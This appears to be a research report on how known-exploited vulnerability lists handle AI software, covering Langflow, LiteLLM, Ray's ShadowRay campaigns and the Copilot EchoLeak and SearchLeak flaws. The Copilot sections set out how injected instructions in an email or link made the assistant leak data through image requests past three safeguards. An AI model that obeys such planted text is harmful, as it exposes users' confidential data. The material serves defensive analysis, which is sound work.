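Sysdig advises anyone whose Langflow server was exposed to replace the passwords and keys stored on it. CISA's entry requires only the usual update or removal, and GCVE's copy marks the forensic check as not required, possibly because CISA listed the flaw before the June directive introduced that check. An agency could therefore update Langflow by the deadline while an attacker still held its OpenAI key.

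### Ordinary flaws, handled in the ordinary way

These entries are a good argument against a separate list for AI. Missing login checks and SQL injection are much older than language models, and none of the nine flaws depends on how a model behaves. Check Point's researchers told ITPro that two other LiteLLM flaws belong to "well understood classes of security error". Expel traces all six Langflow flaws to functions that execute code or run workflows without checking who is making the request and what that person is allowed to do. It recommends continuing to use the CVE system to track flaws in AI tools.

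The existing process could handle these flaws because each had a CVE number and a corrected version. For CVE-2026-33017, outsiders could also record the attacks on their own honeypots without the maker's help. The listings added information about known exploitation to the EPSS scores. When Expel drew up its table, EPSS gave CVE-2026-9198 about 17 per cent and CVE-2026-55255 about 29 per cent, although CISA had already listed both as exploited.

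Listing was not always quick or complete. *CVE-2026-33497* (CrowdSec, 2026) describes another Langflow flaw, which lets a stranger read files on the server, including the secret key that signs users' logins. The security company CrowdSec saw 275 internet addresses try to use the flaw between 19 and 31 August, and it was missing from CISA's 27 August catalogue. However, eight days is not a long delay, and CrowdSec classes the activity as "limited exploitation". *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-0768, by 1 September. In October, *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported attempts on a critical flaw in the same product.

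People also often criticise the catalogue for delays and omissions in its coverage of general software, and a separate AI list would not fix these problems on its own. Its editors would depend on the same honeypots. They would have had little information about CVE-2026-9198, since neither IBM nor CISA has published any details of the attacks.

### Owners who do not know what they run

An organisation can act on a listing only if it knows it has the product. LiteLLM is often a component of other AI platforms and internal tools, so an organisation may be running it without having chosen to install it. Cybernews' *Hackers could steal OpenAI, Anthropic keys through LiteLLM bugs* reports Check Point's warning that many organisations will not know they are exposed. People usually install Langflow on purpose, but Sysdig says data science teams often install it outside the normal security review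 and may not patch it as promptly as the company's main systems.

Organisations normally find such software with a vulnerability scanner, a program that searches their machines for known flaws. Expel chose the three flaws that seemed most likely to be exploited in each of ten AI products, or six for Langflow. It then looked up whether three leading scanner makers, Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7, had each published a check for each flaw.

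Coverage was 100 per cent for Langflow and for Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. It was 78 per cent for LiteLLM and the automation tool n8n, and 44 per cent for four products, including Anthropic's Claude tools. It was 33 per cent for Flowise, a visual builder much like Langflow, and 22 per cent for software from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Expel put coverage at 60 per cent overall, and at 94 per cent for eleven flaws that it counted as AI entries in CISA's catalogue.

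These percentages are rough. Each product was scored on nine checks, three flaws in each of three scanners, so Hugging Face's 22 per cent is two out of nine. Expel gives LiteLLM 78 per cent in a table and 89 per cent in its text, a difference of one check. For Tenable, Expel counted only the checks filed under artificial intelligence, although other Tenable modules also cover AI flaws, and Qualys rarely publishes its identifiers. Both probably lower the figures. Expel also included flaws with only a proof of concept or a high EPSS score, so some of the gaps are for flaws that attackers may never have used.

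The difference between 94 and 60 per cent is still large. Expel attributes it to scanner makers hurrying to cover flaws that get a lot of attention, as CISA-listed flaws do. If that is right, a list that included more AI products would probably improve coverage of them, which is the best practical argument for such a list. But widely used products also attract attackers and scanner makers. Langflow accounts for six of the eleven listed flaws, and scanner makers might have covered a product that popular anyway.

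A scanner may also miss LiteLLM when it is inside another product, so owners need to know what each product contains. CISA acknowledged this problem in its 2025 Langflow entry, noting, according to GCVE's copy, that the flaw affects a common open-source component or protocol used by different products, but it did not name those products. An AI-specific exploited list could be more useful than the catalogue here if its editors named the products that contain LiteLLM, though that would take far more work than copying the relevant entries.

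### Which of the September flaws are AI flaws?

Whoever kept such a register would have to decide what belongs in it. On 2 September 2026 CISA added seven flaws in six products. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists them with their deadlines:

| Product | What it is | Flaws | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | gateway to AI models | 1 | 16 September |
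| Starlette | Python library for building web services | 1 | 16 September |
| JFrog Artifactory | store for software packages | 1 | 5 September |
| Kestra | tool for scheduling and running workflows | 1 | 5 September |
| Sangoma Switchvox | business telephone system | 1 | 5 September |
| SonicWall SMA1000 | remote-access appliance | 2 | 5 September |

CISA's alert, which Viry.cz reproduces, lists the flaws by product and type of weakness but doesn't mark which ones concern AI. In *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, Callahan (2026) counted LiteLLM, Starlette and Artifactory as AI infrastructure and called the batch the first in which AI components made up nearly half. Callahan's list of the other four flaws is partly wrong, but the reasons for counting these three are clear enough. LiteLLM is an AI product, Starlette is a component of LiteLLM and of many MCP servers,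 and companies use Artifactory in the pipelines that build their AI systems.

eSecurity Planet drew the line elsewhere. It singled out LiteLLM, Starlette and Kestra, and grouped Artifactory with the telephone system and the remote-access appliance. Callahan, in turn, put Kestra among the ordinary enterprise products. eSecurity Planet had some reason to include it, since a week earlier Microsoft had described break-ins at Kestra, LiteLLM and another AI tool, RAGFlow, in a single report.

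An editor could define AI software by its purpose, which would leave only LiteLLM. Including the components that AI software depends on would add Starlette, but an online shop built on Starlette has the same flaw, and by that standard OpenSSH and the Linux operating system are AI software too. A definition that covered anything companies use to build or run AI would also take in Artifactory and Kestra. The batch therefore contains one, two or four AI flaws, depending on the definition. None of these definitions gives Callahan's three, and any claim that the share of AI entries is growing depends on a similar choice.

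Expel's eleven AI entries include a flaw in Trivy, a general tool that scans software packages for security problems. Expel also ranks that flaw among LiteLLM's three most important, although the affected versions it names are all versions of Trivy or its add-ons. The other entries are easier to justify, such as Ray, a scheduler that spreads AI computing work over many machines.

For someone running LiteLLM, the Starlette flaw matters as much as a flaw in LiteLLM's own code, because it can let a request bypass login checks. Callahan reports that it has a CVSS score of 6.5 and that some researchers think this understates the danger. A register limited to products made for AI would omit the flaw, while one that covered every component would repeat much of CISA's catalogue. Operators need to know that LiteLLM contains Starlette. A general list could record that in a field for affected AI products,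 without anyone having to decide whether Starlette is AI software.

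## Ray: when the maker says it is not a vulnerability

The developers of Langflow and LiteLLM acknowledged flaws in their programs and released fixes. Ray has a weakness much like Langflow's, since a stranger can make it run code without logging in. But its maker, Anyscale, says the program is supposed to work this way.

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI computing jobs over a cluster of linked machines. Engineers use clusters because the largest models do not fit in one machine's memory. Ray's users include Uber, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* (March 2024).

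Users send jobs to a cluster through Ray's dashboard, which normally listens on network port 8265. A job can contain any command, and by default Ray doesn't check who sent it. Anybody who can reach the port can therefore take over the cluster with one web request. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), includes a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 from CISA's analysts. It also has a "disputed" tag, which the CVE Program uses to mark a contested record without deciding who is right.

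### Anyscale's objection

Researchers reported five flaws in Ray in late 2023, and Anyscale had fixed four of them by 30 November. It refused to fix the fifth, the lack of a login on the dashboard. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) says the missing login is "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". The company argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so anyone who can reach the dashboard is already entitled to run anything and gains no extra power from the missing login. In Anyscale's view, the security boundary is around the cluster, and the owner has to keep untrusted machines outside it.

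Anyscale had considered adding a login but decided against it because it feared that users would trust it too much and neglect their firewalls. The company conceded that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future version as a second line of defence.

### What Oligo found

Oligo sells software that monitors programs as they run, so it has a commercial interest in flaws that ordinary scanners miss. But its evidence is unusually direct, because Ray keeps a history of submitted jobs, and on compromised clusters that history included the attackers' commands. Oligo could see, for instance, that a command to print the machine's password hashes had succeeded several times. It also found cryptocurrency miners running with the attacker's username in the command line, and worked out from one mining pool's public ranking that the attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 miners.

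The clusters also held database passwords, cloud credentials, and keys for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. Oligo showed that attackers could have taken most of these. The evidence of actual theft is clearest for the password hashes.

Oligo's claim that attackers had used the flaw for seven months is weaker. The earliest miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024. The seven months run from 5 September 2023, when an internet address linked to that miner began accepting connections. This does not establish that anyone had broken into a Ray cluster by then. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used reference on attackers' methods, nevertheless gives September 2023 as the start of the campaign, citing Oligo.

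In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, by different attackers. According to *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), the attackers first sent Ray dashboards across the internet a job that told each machine to contact an address they were watching. Any machine that did so had run the command and was therefore open to them. They then used Ray's own scheduler to start cryptocurrency mining programs on every machine in the cluster. They used about 60 per cent of the cluster's capacity, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue, and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. Comments in the attack code suggested that a language model had written parts of it.

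Infected machines searched for other clusters to infect and fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a repository on GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the repository on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

### Exposed, attacked and compromised

Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to count more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. Elsewhere they write "over 200,000" and call this a tenfold increase, which does not fit the "few thousand" they give for early 2024. Some of the servers were honeypots, and Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that "a portion" were vulnerable or compromised. The 230,000 is therefore a count of machines that answered, and nobody knows how many of them an attacker could have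 used.

The earlier counts also differ. In 2024, Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers and of hundreds of compromised clusters. Censys, another company that scans the internet, reported 315 affected hosts worldwide on 28 March in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024). These figures may be compatible, because a cluster can contain many machines behind a single dashboard. The thousands would then be machines and the hundreds separate targets.

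Attempts are easier to record but provide little information about victims. GCVE (2025) includes a report that the Shadowserver Foundation's honeypots recorded exploitation of the flaw on 25 December 2025. Because honeypots are decoys, this isn't evidence that any real system was compromised, but it shows that attackers were still interested in the flaw after the second campaign became public.

Compromises are confirmed only where Oligo saw the attackers' jobs, which it did on hundreds of clusters in 2024. It gave no total for 2025 but described individual cases, including a cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Another victim had left 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets accessible. For an exploited list, one confirmed compromise is stronger evidence than the total number of exposed servers.

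### What Anyscale changed

When Oligo reported the attacks in 2024, Anyscale described the victims as misconfigured clusters. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* describes a tool it released to check whether a cluster is exposed. The owner runs a script on a machine in the cluster, the script finds the ports Ray is using, and a server outside the network tries to connect to them. Anyscale warned that the check could miss an exposed cluster, since a firewall might route a different outside port to Ray. It planned to build the check into Ray 2.11, due that April.

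Ray's promised login took about two years to arrive. Since version 2.52.0, users can choose to require a secret token with each request, but this is off by default. A note added to the CVE record still describes the token as something to use within a controlled network.

### Which lists include the flaw

VulnCheck added CVE-2023-48022 to its exploited list on 26 March 2024, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-48022*. CISA still had not listed it more than two years later. vuln.today's *CVE-2023-48022* marked it as absent from CISA's catalogue in May 2026, and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) showed no notice of a listing in June.

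CISA has given no public reason for not listing the flaw. Its notes on the CVE record come closest to one. On 29 March 2024, three days after VulnCheck's listing, CISA's analysts rated exploitation as "poc", meaning that a proof of concept was public but there was no evidence of real attacks. That rating was hard to defend even then, and it is still on the record. The flaw's score in EPSS, a statistical forecast of exploitation, was 92 per cent in vuln.today's copy, far above the scores of some Langflow flaws that CISA did list.

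On 17 August 2026 CISA listed a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and gave agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The attack uses the same job interface but reaches it through a developer's web browser. The Langflow flaw that CISA listed in 2025 is a useful comparison for both Ray flaws.

| Flaw | How a stranger gets code to run | Maker's response | CISA listing |
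|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | direct request, no login | update that requires a login | 5 May 2025, four weeks after disclosure |
| Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | malicious web page in a developer's browser | fixed in 2.52.0 | 17 August 2026, nine months after disclosure |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | direct request, no login | disputed, optional login since 2.52.0 | none by June 2026 |

### Does it belong on a list?

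Anyscale's argument that a design choice is not a flaw is strongest for clusters run as the documentation describes. A colleague who submits a job inside a closed network has done nothing wrong. A CISA listing would also burden agencies that run such clusters. Because CISA rates the attack as automatable and as giving total control, the June directive would give them three days instead of 60 to deal with an internal cluster that no outsider can reach.

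The argument holds only if nothing untrusted can send requests from inside the network, however, and CVE-2025-62593 is a counterexample. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* explains that Ray tried to block browser requests by checking whether the browser identified itself with the word "Mozilla", but attackers could bypass this in Firefox and Safari. A developer only had to visit a malicious page or load a compromised advertisement. The page then used DNS rebinding, which switches a web address from the attacker's server to the developer's own machine, so that the browser passes the attacker's commands to Ray. GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes the vulnerability to the Ray team's "longstanding decision" not to put authentication on critical functions.

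Anyscale's position is also weaker if users expose Ray by following instructions. Oligo found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters, encouraged people to expose the dashboard, and that templates for installing Ray in the cloud made it listen on every network interface. Anyscale asks whether Ray worked as its designers intended. But for a known-exploited list, it matters more whether attackers did something the system's owner had not permitted, and no owner had permitted the mining.

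Observed harm is nearly enough to justify listing this flaw, because there is a CVE number and evidence from victims' own machines. As a general rule, it would let in too much. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) covers malware that the security lab XLab tracked in July. About 30 per cent of the exploit traffic that XLab observed was aimed at open control interfaces of Docker, which runs packaged software, and 22 per cent at the script console of Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds. Another 10 per cent tried weak passwords. All of this does harm, but a list that included every such practice would be a security manual. Requiring a CVE number is a crude limit, but it at least ensures that somebody has described a particular weakness in a particular product.

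Guidance alone has not stopped attacks on Ray clusters. Ray's documentation already told users to isolate their clusters, but industry experts whom Oligo consulted in 2024 had heard of neither the job interface nor the CVE. Attackers were still finding large open clusters in late 2025, after Anyscale had published its checking tool. Some would nonetheless treat the whole matter as misconfiguration and leave it to guidance. Lumelsky and Elbaz partly agree with that diagnosis, writing that the attackers did not need to exploit a vulnerability and calling the problem "a configuration vulnerability at scale". An entry that simply named Ray would also raise a false alarm for everyone who had set it up safely.

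A listing is also compatible with Anyscale's guidance. The entry could name the condition, a Ray dashboard that untrusted machines can reach, and point to Anyscale's instructions for restricting access. CISA accepts configuration changes as a remedy, so its remediation test does not obviously rule out such an entry.

### Why insecure defaults recur

Much AI infrastructure software begins as a tool for one developer on one machine, where a login is a nuisance. Teams then move it to a shared server without changing its settings. NadMesh searched for such programs, including Ollama and Langflow, which The Hacker News describes as tools that teams "stand up fast and firewall late". The people who install them are usually specialists in AI, not security.

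Running other people's code is often the purpose of the product, so its makers can't just remove the dangerous function. Adding a login may break programs that depend on open access. Oligo reports that Anyscale gave this as a reason for postponing the change and acknowledged the missing authorisation as "technical debt". Anyscale's hosted clusters have authentication switched on, so the risk falls on people who run the free version themselves.

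The first specification of the Model Context Protocol, which LiteLLM uses to connect models to tools, also left authentication out of the core protocol, and the login procedure added in March 2025 is optional. Censys counted 12,520 reachable services using the protocol on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Roughly 90 offered a tool that runs commands. NadMesh's operators put such services at the top of their target list, though attacks on them made up less than 1 per cent of the exploit traffic XLab saw. XLab attached no CVE number to this method of attack, so a list that requires one would exclude it.

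### When a list depends on the maker

CISA's rules require neither the maker's agreement nor a patch, but CISA listed the two flaws in the table that the makers fixed and left out the one that Anyscale disputed. Three cases are too few to prove that the dispute or the missing patch was the reason. The "poc" rating suggests that CISA may have found the evidence of exploitation insufficient and never considered the remedy. But the evidence for Ray was better than the honeypot records that probably contributed to the listing of Langflow's CVE-2026-33017. If a dispute or a missing patch does keep a flaw off the list, a maker can avoid a public listing and its deadlines by declining to fix its product.

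Oligo found that many scanners ignored disputed flaws, and that Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, OSV, did not contain this one. OSV now has an entry for it, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), flagged as disputed. The CVE record lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected, although Oligo saw attackers use the flaw against later ones, so a scanner that checks only version numbers could miss a vulnerable cluster. The site vuln.today advises readers to apply the vendor's patch but reports on the same page that none is available.

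An editor who ignored makers altogether and listed every disputed flaw would sometimes publicise a mistake, because the "disputed" tag can also mean that a report is inaccurate or incomplete. VulnCheck's approach is more sensible, since it relies on evidence of attacks and does not wait for a patch. A publisher could also record the maker's objection in the entry.

For clusters open to the internet, a CISA listing would not change the three-day deadline but would add the forensic check, which may matter more. The second group of attackers Oligo described planted their own login keys and scheduled tasks that reinstalled the malware every 15 minutes, so closing port 8265 alone would not have removed them.

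## EchoLeak: a prompt injection flaw in a hosted assistant

EchoLeak was a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft accepted the report, fixed the flaw and published a CVE number for it, but hardly anyone outside the company could have seen an attack. In the Ray case, by contrast, Anyscale denied that there was a flaw, but outsiders could read the attackers' commands on the victims' machines.

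Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams and runs on Microsoft's servers. Before answering a question, it searches the user's emails and files and adds relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It can search anything its user has permission to open. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

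### How an email could make Copilot leak data

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025. To exploit it, an attacker would send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. Nothing would happen until the employee asked Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent messages. If Copilot's search then picked up the email, the model would read it alongside the employee's confidential material and follow the attacker's instructions.

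Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image whose web address included some of that confidential material. The program displaying the answer loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to a Microsoft service that Copilot's security settings trusted, and that service forwarded it to the attacker. The employee would have seen at most a broken image. This is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

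The researchers got past three Microsoft safeguards, one at each stage. One filter looked for emails containing instructions for Copilot, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved sites limited where images could come from.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system, though the only known attackers were the researchers who found the flaw. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He says a system is exposed whenever it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send data out.

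### What Microsoft could see and customers could not

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 and Aim Labs published its research. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*, Microsoft also said that attackers had not obtained sensitive user data.

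Microsoft was well placed to know whether anyone had exploited the flaw, because the data would have left through one of its own services. If it kept its records for long enough, they would show requests to unfamiliar addresses. It also had an obvious interest in finding no exploitation, though. Nobody has contradicted its statement, but the lack of customer complaints is weak support, because an attacker could use the email to tell Copilot not to mention the email.

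The one piece of evidence customers could have had themselves was the attacker's email, which would have stayed in the employee's mailbox unless somebody deleted it. Finding it would prove an attempted attack, but not that any data had leaked.

Customers might have even less evidence of an attack when an agent browses the web by itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent search the inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The visit came from the provider's servers, so the customer's browser and security software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Here too, there is no evidence of victims.

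### SearchLeak, a year later

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a similar flaw in the search function of Copilot's business version. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search request, and Copilot treated its text as instructions. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), an attacker could have obtained emails, meeting details, files and the one-time security codes that many services send by email. As with EchoLeak, the data left in an image request, this time through Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

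| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2025-32711 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Published | 11 June 2025 | 4 June 2026 |
| Route into Copilot | email | link |
| What the victim does | asks Copilot a question | clicks once |
| Microsoft's CVSS score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Known exploitation | none | none |
| Action for customers | none | none |

Microsoft's scores of 9.3 for EchoLeak and 6.5 for SearchLeak overstate the difference between the flaws. The National Vulnerability Database scored EchoLeak at 7.5, one point above SearchLeak's 6.5, and that point reflects the click that only SearchLeak requires. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak also assumed that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter some data. Microsoft made neither assumption for SearchLeak, although the two attacks sent data out in much the same way.

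Varonis had earlier found a related attack, Reprompt, on the consumer version of Copilot. Its researchers were surprised that the same technique worked on the business version, which has extra safeguards. Each fix had closed one route, but an attacker's instructions could still reach the model by another.

### CISA's three tests

Both Copilot flaws have CVE numbers, so they meet CISA's first criterion, but neither meets the second, evidence of exploitation. *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft's advisory for SearchLeak, lists exploitation as "No". CISA's analysts rated exploitation of EchoLeak as "none" on 14 June 2025, according to the record that GCVE (2025) republishes. Aim Labs had publicly described the attack three days earlier, but the analysts did not give it the "poc" rating they had given Ray, possibly because the method no longer worked.

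The flaws also fail the third test, which requires a clear action for the reader to take. Microsoft's SearchLeak advisory says that users don't need to do anything and that the CVE number is there for transparency.

Evidence of an attack would have changed only the second result. Suppose Microsoft had discovered in July 2025 that someone had used EchoLeak in March. CISA's analysts had rated the flaw as automatable and as giving total control, so under the June 2026 directive a listing would bring a three-day deadline and a forensic check. Microsoft would already have met the deadline, so agencies would only have to do the check, and they would need Microsoft's help with it.

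A known-exploited list is most useful for installed software in the weeks or months between a fix's release and its installation. A hosted service has almost no such period, because the provider releases and installs the fix in one step. The dangerous period for EchoLeak was from January to May, when Microsoft knew of the flaw and customers did not. A public entry then would have let cautious customers switch Copilot off, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw. If attacks had already begun, publishing the entry would have been easier to justify, since at least some attackers would already have known about the flaw.

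Other tools for ranking flaws also handle hosted services badly. On 16 November 2026, about eighteen months after the fix, EPSS still gave EchoLeak a 7 per cent chance of exploitation activity within 30 days, higher than its estimate for about 94 per cent of scored flaws. Anyone who sorts work by EPSS alone would put EchoLeak, which is already fixed and which they cannot patch themselves, ahead of most of the open flaws they can patch.

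### What an entry could do for customers

An entry that listed signs of an attack and the dates when the flaw was open would let customers search old records for past theft. For example, Varonis advises security teams to search for Copilot links that contain unusual instructions, and advises staff to report it if Copilot starts searching their email unasked. Such a search would matter if the mailbox contained passwords, which a thief could still use long after the provider fixed the flaw.

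However, the provider may know which customers were attacked, and warning them directly is more useful than a public notice to everyone. The public entry would mainly help customers the provider had missed or chosen not to warn.

Customers can also limit what the assistant can reach. An employee who can open every salary file in the company exposes all of them through Copilot. Reddy and Gujral recommend giving assistants the least access they need and separating outside emails from internal documents in the model's input. They say Microsoft's changes reportedly included options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. Excluding those messages makes Copilot less useful, because some of them are relevant to the user's question.

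None of this advice depends on a particular CVE number. It was sensible before EchoLeak and would have reduced the damage from SearchLeak too. Still, proof that attackers had used such a flaw might persuade a manager to accept a less capable assistant, and researchers' demonstrations are less persuasive.

Buyers could also use entries to hold providers to account by comparing how many exploited flaws each provider had and how long each stayed open. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, which a customer might reasonably raise when renewing a contract. But Microsoft chose to publish these flaws, and a provider that published nothing would look better. The comparison would be fair only if all providers had to report exploitation.

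Current records would also make such comparisons difficult. GCVE (2026) lists another Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-42827, which Microsoft published in May 2026 under the same title as EchoLeak and SearchLeak, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability". Microsoft gave the EchoLeak and SearchLeak attack chains one CVE number each, whereas the two flaws in the Langflow chain that IBM disclosed have separate numbers. Outside the CVE system, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry for SearchLeak, *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), although nobody has reported a victim. A simple count of entries would therefore be a poor measure of an assistant's safety.

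### The CVE rules for hosted services

The CVE Program's current rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and allow CVE numbers for flaws in hosted services. If every known affected product exists only as a hosted service, the numbering authority must add the tag "exclusively-hosted-service". EchoLeak's record has this tag. Under the rules, a flaw should get a number whether or not a fix exists.

The programme recommends, but does not require, that authorities disclose a flaw and give it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. EchoLeak meets the first condition even though customers had nothing to install. If a provider finds a flaw itself and tells nobody, no outsider can object.

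Under the rules, a record should have enough detail to identify the flaw, and the rules mention dates as well as version numbers. Dates would suit a service that changes without visible versions, since a record could show that the flaw was open until a certain day in May. EchoLeak's record has a dash in place of a version, and no dates for when Copilot was vulnerable. An editor listing an exploited flaw in a hosted service could therefore ask for better records without asking the programme for new rules.

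### Whether AI weaknesses should have CVE numbers

NVIDIA would assign vulnerability identifiers to flaws in applications but almost never to flaws in models. It sorts the proposals for assigning them to models into ordinary bugs in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, and statistical behaviour that any model shows. In NVIDIA's view, assigning identifiers to statistical behaviour adds noise because no one can act on it.

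EchoLeak fits NVIDIA's argument well because Microsoft's reported changes were to the application. They stripped certain links and images from incoming messages and restricted what Copilot would read. The records collected in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* show that other makers have also numbered prompt injection flaws as flaws in their applications. GitLab numbered one that could reveal the contents of a private issue, a kind of discussion page, and told customers which versions fixed it. The security company Tenable numbered another in the coding tool Windsurf, which could treat a file's name as an instruction. Tenable's record mentions the model in use but lists Windsurf as the affected product.

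GitLab's record could easily become a list entry if someone exploited the flaw, since it has a number, affected versions and an update. Prompt injection therefore does not by itself rule out an entry. Copilot's customers have no action to take because Copilot is a hosted service.

NVIDIA's rule gives a number to each route that someone closes, but not to the weakness the cases share, which is the model's tendency to obey text it was only supposed to read. Varonis points out that SearchLeak sent data out through old kinds of web flaw, which the injected instruction made useful. A long series of closed routes might mean that a provider is careful or that its design keeps producing new routes.

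Palo Alto Networks objects that the existing programme leaves out backdoored models and poisoned datasets. It wants to extend the programme rather than start a new one, because organisations already use it and would adopt the change faster. The current rules allow a number for a product that someone has modified to be malicious but not for general-purpose malicious code, so a model built to be malicious from the start would probably not qualify. NVIDIA's one exception also covers deliberately backdoored models, although NVIDIA often prefers checks on where a model came from. The two companies therefore disagree less about such models than their general positions suggest.

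Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, one of whom works at Palo Alto Networks, raise a more fundamental objection in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that simply applying existing cybersecurity methods to AI is "doomed to fail". Most attacks on AI work on virtually any model, and researchers have already catalogued the weaknesses they exploit, so collecting more examples is of little use. They want reports to record which weaknesses attackers are actually exploiting, and propose that an independent third party oversee the reporting.

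NVIDIA starts from the same fact, that an attack may work on every model, and concludes that a number for each model would give readers no information. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that reports should concentrate on exploitation. These conclusions are compatible, because customers could use product numbers to see what to update, and developers could use a separate record of exploited techniques to choose what to test against.

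Specialists have not settled how to classify the flaws that get CVE numbers. One weakness type covers language model prompts, but according to CIRCL's copy of its guidance, indirect prompt injection and jailbreaking may belong under a different type. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general type for injection flaws and SearchLeak under command injection, so an editor who searched the CVE list for the language model prompt type would miss both.

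The programme's draft guidance on AI flaws covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files, according to the CVE Board's October 2025 minutes. Board members wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. They had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post.

### When is a flaw in a model fixed?

Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak used to send data out, and anyone could test whether it was closed. It is harder to tell whether a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions has been fixed, because further training or a better filter may make attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out.

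If a hidden instruction works 40 per cent of the time and a provider's changes reduce this to 2 per cent, the provider could fairly call this a twentyfold improvement. An attacker who emails the instruction to 200 employees would still expect about four leaks, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent. A list that marks entries only as "fixed" or "unfixed" would either mislead readers or give the provider no credit. The CVE rules allow an authority to assign a new number to the vulnerability that remains after an incomplete fix or to keep the old one, but they don't set an acceptable success rate for attacks.

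Bieringer and colleagues explain why testing may not settle the matter. Attackers can vary their input in almost unlimited ways, and researchers have found it hard to evaluate defences for large models. Someone often finds inputs that a new defence misses, and the defenders have to start again. Bieringer and colleagues also point out that attacks on AI can occur query by query, so one weakness might produce far more incidents than an ordinary software bug. A list that gave each incident its own entry would soon be unusable.

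After an entry appears, the provider may also replace the model behind an assistant without changing its name, and an attack that failed on the old model may work on the new one. Bieringer and colleagues ask for an exact identifier, such as a version number, that the person reporting a flaw can see. Without it, an editor could date an attack but could not reliably say which model it had worked on or whether that model was still in use.

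Bieringer and colleagues add that a model's behaviour may come from bad training data, weights reused from another model, or the code, and that it may be impossible to prove which. Providers also keep models and data secret, so outsiders may be unable to repeat an attack exactly. The researchers suggest finding the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a public model, so that other developers can test their own. But if an investigator misidentifies the cause, the demonstration may have little to do with the original attack.

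### How AI vendors treat reports

Outsiders who find a flaw in a hosted service usually have to report it to the provider, as Aim Labs and Varonis did. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods at the University of Edinburgh, examined AI companies' policies for accepting such reports. Its sample of 264 companies came from product lists by the market research company Gartner. The sample included model makers, AI application companies and suppliers of training tools, but not businesses that had only added a chatbot to their websites.

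Of these 264 companies, 96 (36 per cent) had no channel for reports, and only 48 (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the companies into 46 that clarified which AI reports they wanted, 115 that accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 restrictive companies that rejected AI reports or, in most cases, had no channel. The 115 companies that did not mention AI might well accept a report like EchoLeak, since it concerns stolen data, but a researcher could not know this in advance.

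The 48 policies that mention AI differ a great deal in what they accept:

| Type of problem | Share that treats it as in scope |
|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 90% |
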